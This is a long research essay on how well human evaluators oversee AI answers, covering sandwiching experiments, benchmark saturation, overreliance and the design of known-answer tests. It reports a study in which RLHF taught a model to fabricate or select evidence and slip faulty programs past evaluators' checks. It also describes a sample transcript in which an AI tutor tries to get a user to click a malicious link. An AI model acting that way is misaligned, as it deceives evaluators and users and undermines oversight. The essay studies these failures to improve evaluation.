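The model did best alone when it reasoned through each question 20 times and gave the answer from the reasoning that an automatic rater scored highest. People who used the model still beat this by about 10 points on both tasks, so they weren't simply copying its answers. Both expert figures come from outside this experiment. The 90% is what the creators of MMLU supposed a committee of experts would score, and the 93.5% comes from readers of QuALITY who had no time limit.

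The results leave out one person from each group. Without the model, these two were right 84% of the time on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, compared with 57% and 49% for the others. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model. That rule is sensible for this experiment, but the excluded participants working alone scored higher than the remaining four did with AI help and a vote, although on different questions. A panel can miss what one member knows, and without an answer key, nobody could have been sure which member to listen to.

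### When the group was still wrong

With the model's help, the group verdict was wrong on 22 of the 100 MMLU questions and 14 of the 100 QuALITY questions. Because there were so few questions, the underlying error rates could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31% on MMLU and from 9% to 22% on QuALITY.

The group could reach a wrong verdict without most of its members agreeing on it, because the researchers weighted votes by confidence. For each option, they multiplied together the probabilities that the four participants had given it, and the option with the highest product won. One person who is certain of an answer therefore outvotes three people who agree on another answer with 60% confidence. Bowman and colleagues don't report how the individual votes split, so some of the 22 wrong answers may have had only one supporter. An 80% agreement threshold would require all four participants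 to agree.

Voting helped less than expected from independent errors, which hints that people shared some of their mistakes. If four people were each right 75.4% of the time, and their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, a simple vote with ties broken at random would get about 92% of the questions right. The real group, with the model, got 78%. Without the model, the same calculation gives 74%, compared with an actual 66%. On QuALITY, the group also scored below the calculated figure, but the gap was smaller with the model (86% instead of 93%) than without it (50% instead of 62%).

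Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because some questions are harder than others for everyone. But on MMLU the shortfall was larger when people had help, even though each of them was more accurate. We would expect this if all four were repeating some of the same false claims from the same model, but the comparison is too small to prove that they were.

### Confidence on questions people couldn't check

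On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On QuALITY, confidence rose even more, from 38% to 75%, but accuracy rose from 49% to 77%, so people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

Participants' notes suggest a reason for the difference. On QuALITY, participants asked the model for quotations and searched the text for them. Even when the model paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive word that they could search for. On MMLU, they had no text to search and couldn't use the web, so they could check the model only against what they already knew and its other answers.

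Bowman and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. One question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The recorded answer is authoritarian. The participant first asked the model about the experiment in general, and it described the benefits of democratic groups. In a new conversation, the participant asked whether laissez-faire leadership produced the most work. The model answered no and added that a democratic leader had the most productive group. In a third conversation, it also denied that authoritarian leadership had produced the most work. The participant chose democratic leadership.

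Asking about each option in a separate conversation was careful, and other participants had found it useful, because the model couldn't adapt its answer to its earlier ones. But the same false belief affected every conversation, so the answers all supported the same option. In the second conversation, the answer was that laissez-faire leadership produced the least work, and in the third, that authoritarian leadership was the least effective. This difference was the one clue that something was wrong, but both answers still left democratic leadership as the obvious choice.

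The group's confidence was even less reliable than its members' confidence. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, combining the votes produced the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of these verdicts were right. About 16 of the group's 22 wrong verdicts therefore had maximum confidence. On QuALITY, 89 questions reached the maximum and 88% of those verdicts were right, so about 11 of the 14 wrong verdicts had maximum confidence.

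Multiplying probabilities makes sense if participants' errors are independent. If two people are each 80% sure of the same answer and the other two have no idea, multiplying gives a combined confidence of about 98%. But if the two got their answer from the same model, the calculation counts one source twice.

If a tester had sent every verdict below maximum confidence to an expert, the expert would have reviewed 16 questions on MMLU and corrected about six wrong verdicts. The remaining 16 wrong verdicts would have passed without review.

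The experiment can't show that these mistakes were a stable wrong consensus. Participants answered different questions with and without the model and had only one level of help, so the experiment couldn't test whether an answer to a given question would change with more effort. Asking them again after another hour with the model wouldn't have tested this either, because they had already seen the right answers. AI help raised both accuracy and confidence but left a substantial number of confident mistakes, some of which might have disappeared with more work.

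### Reading for 45 seconds and reading the whole text

The reading questions also include a case where more time clearly helped. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, the collection that supplied the stories for the debate experiments. They wanted questions that a reader couldn't answer by skimming, so they tested every question on people in a hurry.

Twenty-two writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, wrote the questions and earned a bonus for those that were difficult but fair. Five people then tried each question, earning 20 cents for each right answer. They could study the question and its four options for as long as they liked, but once they opened the text they had 40 seconds to search it and five more seconds to choose an answer. If most of the five missed the question, it went into the hard half of the collection, which has 3,360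 of the 6,737 questions.

Other readers had no time limit and typically spent 50 to 60 minutes reading a text and answering 20 questions about it. To measure how well people can do, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer 367 of the questions this way. Their majority answer matched the key on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

So on questions that most hurried readers had missed, a vote of unhurried readers was usually right. A tester who stopped after 45 seconds would have seen a majority failing on half of the collection, and more time reversed nearly all of those failures. (The key is itself a majority vote of the question's writer and earlier unhurried readers, so the 89.1% is agreement between two groups who had both read carefully.)

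The hurried readers hadn't necessarily agreed on a wrong answer, though. A question still counted as hard if two of the five chose the right option and the other three each chose a different wrong one, even though the right answer was then the most common choice. Pang and colleagues also counted running out of time without choosing as a mistake. The hard half therefore contains questions on which people chose different answers, guessed or gave no answer, as well as some on which they were probably misled in the same way.

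Some questions also landed in the hard half by chance. Five people are a small sample, and a different five might have done better on a borderline question even in 45 seconds. Accuracy under time pressure also rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because people got better at searching with practice. But neither chance nor practice is likely to account for most of the improvement to 89.1%.

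More time makes a large difference once people have enough of it to read the text, but the gain may not appear before then. People who had 45 seconds answered 48.2% of the questions correctly overall. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, who had five minutes without the model, answered 48.6% correctly. These were different people and different selections of questions, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, a tester who had tried only these two time limits could easily have concluded that more time makes no difference.

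Extra time on the mammography problem didn't give the students in Nairobi the way of thinking they lacked. More time did let the hurried readers find the facts they needed on the page, and most of them had no earlier conviction that could interfere.

### Questions that a search engine doesn't answer

Time and access to information don't always solve the problem. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by specialists. The team created it for experiments on scalable oversight, according to the benchmark directory LabIndex. Several members of the team also worked on QuALITY or on the debates about stories.

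Experts with PhDs in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized afterward. Highly skilled people from outside the field got only 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. These non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on a question, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI benchmarks.

This is a lot of effort for a gain of nine points over guessing. The web contains most of the facts a chemist uses, but someone who doesn't know chemistry may not know which facts matter or how to combine them. In this respect, GPQA resembles the physics debates more than the reading test.

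As on other four-option questions, low accuracy doesn't prove that people agreed on a wrong answer. At 34% accuracy, a single wrong option would need just over half of all the wrong answers to be chosen more often than the right one.

That may have happened on some questions and not on others, but the average can't show this. To tell whether the web pulled people toward the same mistake or merely failed to help them, one would need to know which option each person chose on each question, and how those choices looked after less research.

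Evaluators could plausibly make the same mistake. If a search for the obvious keywords leads to a page that seems to answer the question but doesn't apply to it, everyone who searches carefully may find the same page. They would then be more confident than people who had guessed, and further searching would tend to turn up similar pages.

### When the model scores higher than the experts

All of these experiments rely on the non-experts knowing less than whoever supplies the answer key, and sandwiching also needs the model to fall between the two. This was easy to arrange in 2022, when Bowman and colleagues used a model that scored between 57% and 66% on MMLU, well below the 90% they took as the expert level. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that models have since passed 90% on MMLU. A current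 model alone would therefore beat the 78% that four people and their assistant achieved together.

The same has happened on GPQA. Its most common version is now GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 especially difficult and well-made questions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 96.0% for the company's new model and 92.6% to 95.3% for five other recent models. These are a developer's own figures, but independent results are similar. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the highest score on September 1, 2026 was 95.45%, and the company has stopped testing new models because their scores no longer differ much.

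LabIndex puts expert accuracy on the Diamond questions at 81.3%, about 15 points below the best models. People often compare the models' scores with the experts' 65% instead, which makes the difference about 31 points, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives that 65% figure for the Diamond questions. Even a 15-point difference is too large for the experts to act as the final check.

Suppose an expert with average accuracy checks the model's answers against their own. Out of 198 questions, the model gets about eight wrong and the expert about 37. The expert can therefore be right where the model is wrong on at most eight questions, while the model is right and the expert wrong on at least 29. If the expert overruled the model whenever they disagreed, they would introduce more errors than they fixed. They might still find the model's mistakes by examining its reasoning, but their own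 answers are no longer a good standard for judging it.

Testers can still use an answer key to check whether non-experts are right, even when experts can't match the model. A question's writer can choose a subject they know unusually well and take as long as they need to work out the answer, while other experts have to answer without preparation. The recorded answers may therefore be more accurate than a typical expert's.

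But the model's high scores create another problem for such a test. A non-expert who copies every answer from the model will also score about 96%, and someone who understands the questions and checks each step may score no higher. With weaker models, participants had to notice many mistakes to do well, so their scores partly reflected their judgment. Now judgment can raise a score only on the eight or so questions the model gets wrong, and the answer key may be wrong on some of those. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of the questions, or 10 to 20 of the 198, may be invalid.

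Researchers can still run informative experiments with old questions if they use a weaker model or make a strong one argue for a wrong answer, as in the debate experiments. They can also give the people who check the answers an advantage other than subject expertise. On QuALITY, an ordinary reader becomes the expert by reading the whole text, and keeps this advantage even when the model is better. But a better model makes fewer mistakes, so participants have fewer chances to catch one.

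Another option is to find harder questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and argues that the usual design for such tests is obsolete. That design combined text-only questions, easily graded answers, tasks of a few hours at most, and human experts who outperform the models. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features. Very long tasks or questions about images could restore the experts' lead for a while. Tasks without short right-or-wrong answers are closer to real work, but grading them means relying on human judgment again.

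Testers need the experts' lead less when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI has collected mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but for which a program can verify a proposed solution. No expert could supply the answer in advance, but a tester can use the program to check whether evaluators were right to accept a proposed solution. This works only where such a program exists, so it wouldn't help with medical advice.

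Some expert-written exams haven't reached this point. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions, the models in OpenAI's table scored between 57% and 65% even with tools such as web search. These models still make enough mistakes on this exam to test whether people notice them, though the next models may not.

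## Evaluators who see an AI's wrong answer

One person can talk another into a mistake when they discuss a question. An AI system can lead many evaluators to make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other, because they may all read the same wrong answer.

Researchers call it "overreliance" when people accept an AI's wrong answer. Average accuracy can hide this, as it can hide other shared errors. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of a set of two-choice questions, and people without it are right 60% of the time on every question. When they see the AI's answer, they accept it nine times in ten and otherwise decide for themselves. Their accuracy rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96% on questions the AI gets right and falls to 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% on questions it gets wrong. Their average accuracy still rises from 60% to 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 6% = 78%.

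The average rises by 18 points with the AI's help, even though nearly everyone now gives the same wrong answer on a fifth of the questions. The average also depends on how often the AI is right in the sample. If it were right on only half of the questions, the same people with the same habits would average 51%, which is worse than without help. To find out how the AI affects people's judgment, a tester has to look separately at the questions it got right and the questions it got wrong.

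### Seeing the AI's two best answers

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) divided their results this way in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including QuALITY, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Other sources included reasoning puzzles, factual questions that require a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. The AI, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, attempted each question 20 times and gave its most common answer.

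First, 420 people answered the questions without seeing the model's answers. They could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The researchers then set aside one source of questions, on which the model was right 98% of the time. On 952 test questions from the other eight sources, the model was right on 68.9% and the majority of people on 49.9%. But on 85 questions the majority was right and the model was wrong, and the model's advice could do the most harm on these.

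The researchers tested assistance on the questions where the model was least confident, because human judgment seemed most useful there. New participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, before giving their own. For others, the model instead split the question into subtasks. The table shows how often individuals were right on 122 test questions, each answered by three people. The model's own answer was right on 46 of these and wrong on 76.

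| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The two suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance, since the interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 13. Xu and colleagues conclude that people relied too much on the model. This is plausible, but the difference between the two gains could also be due to chance. It is about 12 points, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives it a margin of error of about 14.

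People adopted one of the model's two suggestions 77% of the time when its main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the main answer was wrong, 22% of those who adopted a suggestion were still right, because the model's second choice was sometimes correct. By these figures, about 31 of the 56 right answers on these questions were the model's second choice, and nearly half of all answers to them were wrong ones that the model had suggested. Some people would have given these wrong answers without the suggestions, since whatever misleads a model may also mislead people.

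### Whether people chose the same wrong answer

A group can do worse even when its members do slightly better, if their wrong answers cluster around the model's suggestions. In the published totals for the 76 questions the model got wrong, individuals gave 44 right answers without suggestions and 56 with them, but the number of questions the majority got right fell from 19 to 17. That drop could easily be chance. On the 46 questions the model got right, the number the majority got right rose from 24 to 30.

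The pattern is clearer on the web-search questions, although the model got only 14 of them wrong. The number of right individual answers fell only from 13 to 11 out of 42, while right majorities fell from six to two. These questions have no list of options, so people who are wrong on their own may each name a different film or politician. One person with the right answer then has a chance of winning a tie-break, but would lose if the other two had both copied the same suggestion.

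Xu and colleagues also looked at individual questions in the full set of 191 from which the 122 came. On 15 of them, both suggestions were wrong and most people who saw them were wrong too, although most people without suggestions had been right. Eight of these were web-search questions. The rest included jokes to interpret and long logical expressions that a careful person could work through. People seem to have used the suggestion as a shortcut on such tedious questions.

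However, different people answered with and without suggestions, so some majorities would have changed by chance. On 18 other questions, the majority was right even though both suggestions were wrong, but it isn't clear how many of these the people without suggestions also got right. On 20 questions, the majority didn't choose a correct suggestion, sometimes because it came second and people seemed to fix on the first.

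The model probably led some groups toward its wrong answers, but the experiment can't show how strongly they then agreed. With three people per question, an 80% threshold requires all three to give the same answer, and the published results don't report how often that happened.

### Splitting a question into parts

A system might avoid overreliance by asking people only about the parts of a question that are difficult for it. In the subtask condition, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, answered each one and rated its confidence in the answer. It sent the parts with confidence below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, to a person, then combined the results into a final answer.

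This gave people no significant advantage over working without suggestions, whether the model was right or wrong. The paper is inconsistent about whether participants saw the model's answers to the parts. According to its description of the method, they did, but its analysis of overreliance assumes they didn't, so the results can't show whether hiding the answers helps.

The method also produced a new shared error. Seventeen of the 122 questions asked whether the AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The majority was right on 9 of these without suggestions and on 13 with two suggestions, but with subtasks every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, an assistant acting as a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this question into ten parts about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them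 asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so even a participant who answered every part carefully had no chance to point out the problem.

On the reading questions, only 0.5% of the parts went to a person. Final answers were right 62.5% of the time under majority scoring, the same as the model's own answers. If several people had approved these answers, their agreement would mostly have reflected the model's output.

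### Questioning the AI about its answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that recorded how sure people were before and after they consulted an AI. Participants knew that the AI was usually right but not always.

The first study had 192 participants from an online recruitment site. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had already put the questions to the AI, a version of GPT-3.5, and it had answered three of each participant's four correctly and one incorrectly. Participants first made their own guess, then questioned the AI for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes per question, without using any other source. Half of them began by reading two arguments written by the AI, one for each option.

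People were right 55% of the time at the start and 71% after talking to the AI. The AI alone would have scored 75%, so people would have done slightly better by copying its answers. In the earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people using a model scored higher than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed that data and found that on the exam questions, people were less often right after longer conversations. This may mean that people did well by answering what they already knew and otherwise trusting the model, though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

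The 71% average again combines two very different results. Participants were right on 72 (37.5%) of the 192 questions the AI had got wrong, which implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions it had got right.

Even so, people gained more confidence in the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. The odds they gave a right answer rose to about 4.5 times their earlier level, and the odds they gave a wrong one to about 2.2 times. Someone who started at 50% confidence would have ended at 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one. In 40 of the 72 conversations where people avoided the AI's error, they had caught it contradicting itself, worked out the right answer from information it gave, or both. In another 20, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation.

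Reading arguments for both options made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. It didn't reliably improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. By one common measure of how well confidence matches the truth, people who hadn't read the arguments did better. They trusted the AI more, which helped on average because it was right three times out of four.

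### Twenty minutes of research

Giving evaluators seven minutes with a chatbot and no way to check its claims is a limited test of whether effort helps. The second study by Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers much more time and better pay. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-choice questions on the same kinds of subject for $17.50 a question. They rated both options before seeing the AI's answer, again after reading it, and once more after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. The AI, now GPT-4, was right on 75% of the questions.

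Half of the participants also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 itself had written. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options used different verbs, and the list included the exact meaning of each. Looking these up would help someone check the AI's claim that one verb means crying and the other screaming.

Accuracy was 73% with the guidance and 74% without it, slightly below the AI's own 75%. The three ratings show that people moved toward the AI's answer after reading it and became more confident in it after researching it, including when it was wrong. This matters more than the similar average accuracies because it shows individuals becoming more confident in a mistake as they put more effort into the same question.

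Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have become more confident each time they confirmed one. Another possible explanation is that easily found web pages support the same wrong answers GPT-4 gives, in which case even an unbiased reader would become more confident in them. Having other people research the same questions without seeing the AI's answers could separate the two explanations.

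Ten people researched all 48 questions without the AI and were right 73% of the time, so seeing the AI's answers had not given the other participants any clear advantage. It may have made them more alike, though. The standard deviation of scores was only 4 percentage points among participants who saw the AI's answers but no guidance, compared with 12 points among the ten who worked without the AI. Two of those ten scored higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers.

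That is less variation than luck alone would produce if each person had a 74% chance on every question. Over 48 questions, chance would give a standard deviation of about 6 points. A smaller spread suggests that most people got the same questions right and the same ones wrong, as they would if they were following the same adviser. (Questions that are easy or hard for everybody also reduce the spread, and ten people are a small comparison group.)

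The guidance may have failed because it was poor. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested lines of research likely to help a non-expert, and only half of the ones GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Following the others left people less time for their own ideas. The guidance was also meant to lower people's trust in the AI when it was wrong, but it lowered their trust only when the AI was right.

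Motivation may have been a problem too. Recchia and colleagues warn that participants in both studies probably varied in how hard they tried, and at least one freelancer had somebody else do the work. Among the first 67 participants, the group with guidance did slightly worse than the group without it. The researchers then offered the remaining 39 an extra $15 for each right answer and told them they could spend more than 20 minutes. The difference disappeared, but few people used the extra time, and confidence in the AI's wrong answers still rose.

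The published results don't show how the votes split on each question, so we can't tell from them whether a given question ended in a stable wrong consensus. They do show that confidence in an error grew with more work, which is one ingredient of such a consensus.

### An AI trained to win approval

In these experiments, the AI's mistakes weren't designed to fool anybody, but training could change that. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. If evaluators tend to miss certain errors, this training may favor those errors.

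Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer to a two-option QuALITY question, and ten students had ten minutes to check each computer program. Both groups judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

Training barely improved the model's outputs, but evaluators approved them more often. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before and 65.1% after. On the programming task, the share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. They were also more often confident when they approved a wrong output.

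The trained model had learned to invent or select evidence for its answers. Its faulty programs often passed the about two or three simple checks that people ran on each one. If all the evaluators try the same easy checks, they will all approve the same broken program, which is another way to agree on an error without any discussion.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this finding in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems and re-ran one of the three set-ups, they found no evidence for the original claims. Re-running one set-up doesn't prove that ordinary training never has the effect, but the increases that Wen and colleagues measured shouldn't be taken as typical of it.

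This criticism applies less to the error rates before training. Evaluators with three minutes accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers they saw from a model not yet trained to win their approval. More time might have helped a lot, as it usually does on QuALITY, but this study didn't vary the time limit.

### When the better average is worth it

Help from an AI often makes people more accurate on average, so a tester who withholds it to avoid shared errors may end up with more errors in total.

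The reply is right when people make separate decisions, such as teachers who each grade their own students' essays. What matters then is the total number of mistakes. In the example at the start of this section, following the AI reduces that number whenever the AI is right more than 60% of the time, because that is how often people are right without it. (It would reduce the number even further if they always followed it. A review of 106 experiments that Recchia and colleagues cite found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.)

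The situation is different when a group gives a single verdict and the tester treats agreement as a sign that the verdict is right. Suppose 11 people from the same example vote, and a consensus requires at least nine to agree. Without the AI, each person is right with probability 0.6. With it, each is right with probability 0.96 when the AI is right and 0.06 when the AI is wrong. Apart from the AI's influence, their errors are independent.

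| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers right | 60.0% | 78.0% |
| Majority right | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| Consensus on the right answer | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| Consensus on the wrong answer | 0.6% | 19.5% |
| No consensus | 87.5% | 1.2% |

The AI improves individual accuracy by 18 points and majority accuracy by about 5. It also makes a wrong consensus more than 30 times as common. With 17 or more people, the majority would be more accurate without the AI, because a larger group cancels out scattered errors but not errors that come from the AI.

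Suppose the tester accepts every consensus and sends all other questions to an expert who is always right. Out of 100 questions, the tester sends about 87.5 to the expert and accepts 0.6 wrong verdicts with the group without the AI, compared with 1.2 sent and 19.5 wrong verdicts accepted with the group that has it. The AI therefore saves about 86 expert reviews but adds about 19 wrong verdicts, so it is worth using if preventing one wrong verdict is worth less than about four and a half reviews. That may be a good trade for sorting customer complaints but a very bad one for approving medical advice.

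The example exaggerates the contrast. People without an AI often share errors too, so they would reach a wrong consensus more than 0.6% of the time. Participants in the studies also deferred to the AI less often than nine times in ten, so they would reach fewer wrong consensuses but leave more questions for the expert.

The tester could avoid the choice by showing people the AI's answer only when it is likely to be right. But the AI's own confidence was a poor guide to this in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, who tried rules that used it to choose between the AI's answer and the people's. Their procedure picked the people's answer on nine of the 85 questions that only the people got right. On the transcripts that might involve deception, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

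## How to build and read a test with known answers

Most of the experiments so far used questions that researchers picked to study a particular mistake or kind of help. Someone who relies on evaluators for real work needs to know how often they settle on a wrong answer with the help they actually get. To find out, a tester can mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work, increase the evaluators' effort in steps, and compare their stable verdicts with the answer key.

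The order of the steps matters:

1. Choose the items and establish their answers by a route that doesn't involve the evaluators. Give the key to someone who has no contact with them.
2. Hide the items among ordinary questions.
3. Write down the effort levels, the share of evaluators that makes a consensus, and the levels over which an answer has to stay the same to count as stable.
4. Collect answers and confidence at each level, without telling anyone whether they were right.
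5. List the stable verdicts, and only then open the key.

A tester who already knows the score can improve it in many ways, such as raising the threshold, adding another effort level, or discarding a question as ambiguous only when the evaluators got it wrong. Even an honest tester can do this, since each decision can seem reasonable by itself. It is better to look for ambiguous questions before anyone answers them, for example by trying to defend the wrong answer, as the OpenAI debate team did.

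The tester should also decide in advance whose answers to leave out. In one of the bat-and-ball experiments, the researchers excluded 19 people who already knew the problem, and 21% of the rest answered correctly. With those 19 included, the figure would have been 33%. Either choice is defensible, but only if the tester makes it before seeing how it changes the result.

### Control questions in crowdsourcing

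Researchers and companies that pay many people online to do small tasks often include questions with known answers, called control or gold questions, mainly to catch people who answer without reading.

Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, paid workers 5 cents to rate a Wikipedia article and suggest improvements. Of the 210 suggestions, 48.6% were useless, such as "None" or the same sentence pasted under every article. They then changed the task so that workers first had to count the article's references, images and sections and supply a few keywords. Useless suggestions fell to 2.5%, and the median time per article rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds. The correlation between the workers' ratings and those of experienced Wikipedia administrators rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

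This improved the ratings, but it would be a problem in a test. Kittur and colleagues suggest that questions like these show workers that someone will examine their answers. If evaluators can see which questions are checks, the tester learns how they behave under inspection, and their ordinary work may be worse. (Some of the extra time went into the counting itself. Different people also took part in the second round, and eight workers had produced 73% of the suspicious responses in the first.)

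Feedback changes evaluators too. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* compares several standard ways of improving quality on a task where people draw boxes around objects in pictures. The only one that worked was giving workers visible gold questions and periodically telling them how accurate they were. That is a good way to train evaluators, but measuring them requires other items that they get no feedback on.

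*reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) describes a web security tool of the same name that showed website visitors two distorted words from scanned books. The system already knew one word, which served as a control, and text-recognition software had failed to read the other. Visitors had no easy way to tell which answer counted, because the two words appeared in random order and the control words were also ones the software couldn't read.

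reCAPTCHA got some of its control words from its visitors. If the first three people typed the same thing for an unknown word, and neither of two text-recognition programs had read it that way, the system used their reading as the correct answer for later visitors. This works for faded print, where people's mistakes are mostly scattered typing errors. When the researchers compared the system's output with professional transcriptions of 50 newspaper articles, 99.1% of the words were right. With misleading questions, the same rule would put shared mistakes into the answer key. If the first three people named Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania, a later visitor who correctly answered Harrisburg would fail the check.

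Payment can cause a similar problem. In *Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data*, Su, Pavlov and colleagues paid workers one cent per answer for tasks such as deciding whether two listings described the same hotel. They told workers that only answers that agreed with the majority would be paid. Under that rule, someone who knows the right answer to a question that most people get wrong earns more by giving the wrong one. A tester should pay a flat rate or pay for answers that match the key, since paying for agreement may create the consensus the test is supposed to examine.

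Ordinary control questions are also too easy for detecting shared mistakes. Anyone who pays attention can count the pictures in an article, but an attentive person can still wrongly answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem. The known-answer items have to be about as hard as the real questions, and hard in the same ways.

Evaluators may still recognize a known-answer item because it is shorter or neater than the questions around it, or because the tester has used it many times. Famous puzzles are even easier to recognize, since people remember the answers. Higher effort levels make recognition more likely, because an evaluator with half an hour and a search engine can find the puzzle online, and the puzzle may be in an AI assistant's training data. Accuracy then rises with effort on the test items but not on the real questions. Changing the names and numbers makes a puzzle harder to find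 online, but someone who remembers the trick will still recognize it.

To check that the known-answer questions are well disguised, the tester can mix them with ordinary questions and ask a few people who know about the test to pick them out. If they do much better than chance, some evaluators can probably spot them too. The tester can also ask evaluators at the end whether they had seen any of the questions before.

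Crowdsourcing companies can use control questions to dismiss people who do badly. A tester can do this too, but needs to measure the remaining evaluators on a different set of items. Some of them will have passed the first set by luck, so their score on it will be too high.

### The same evaluators or new ones

If the same evaluators answer at every level, the tester can see which individuals change their minds. But people remember their earlier answers and may defend them. On the bat-and-ball problem, people who had worked out the wrong prices were much worse at checking them than people who were given the same prices. Someone who has already answered may therefore keep a wrong answer after thirty minutes of thought, even though a new person given the same time would have avoided it.

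People also drop out, which can raise average accuracy without anyone improving. Brown Institute's *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2017) describes crowd workers whose accuracy stayed much the same whatever standard the requester set. Those who fell short of the standard tended to leave. Suppose 14 of 20 evaluators are right 80% of the time and the other six are right half the time. Their average accuracy is 71%. If three of the weaker ones leave before the next level, the average rises to almost 75%.

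Using new evaluators at each level avoids both problems if the tester assigns people to levels at random. This takes more people, and some verdicts will change by chance. Suppose 80% of all evaluators would give the same answer to a question, and the tester asks 20 of them and requires at least 16 to agree. The question passes about 63% of the time. So in 47% of cases, two groups of 20 given the same amount of time would differ on whether there is a consensus.

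Using the same people doesn't remove this noise, because people contradict themselves. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), raters judged the safety of chatbot conversations, and 19 of them did the task again four months later. Eleven of the 19 contradicted their own earlier ratings at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. (Each conversation came with 25 questions, so they gave a very large number of ratings.)

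With either design, it helps to add a group that repeats one level with no increase in effort. If 5% of verdicts change between two groups that both had five minutes, then a 5% change between five minutes and thirty doesn't show that the extra time had any effect. Koriat's geography experiment had no such group.

Whether to use the same evaluators throughout or bring in new ones depends on how the real verdicts are reached. If a committee works on a question until it is satisfied, the test should keep the same people together, because their attachment to earlier answers is part of what the test should measure. If difficult questions go to new reviewers, the test should use new reviewers too. If the real procedure isn't fixed, I would use new evaluators, because that makes it easier to separate the effect of effort from the effects of memory and dropout.

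### Picked items and sampled items

A tester can pick items that are likely to mislead people or draw them at random from the real task. Picking misleading items lets the tester show with little effort that a stable wrong consensus is possible, but not how often it happens. Koriat picked his misleading lines and geography statements this way.

The way questions are chosen can make a large difference to the results. Koriat describes a 1994 study by Juslin, who asked people to choose general-knowledge questions that would make a good test. Those who answered these questions were strongly overconfident, but the overconfidence disappeared on randomly drawn questions. The people choosing the questions had apparently favored ones with a tempting wrong answer, though no one had asked them to.

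Knowing the answer helps people spot misleading questions. When Koriat showed students the right answer to each geography question, they flagged 64% of the misleading questions as misleading and 35% of those that most people get right. Students who hadn't seen the answers did no better than chance. A test writer with an answer key can therefore find plenty of misleading questions, but nobody can use this method on real questions, where the answers are unknown.

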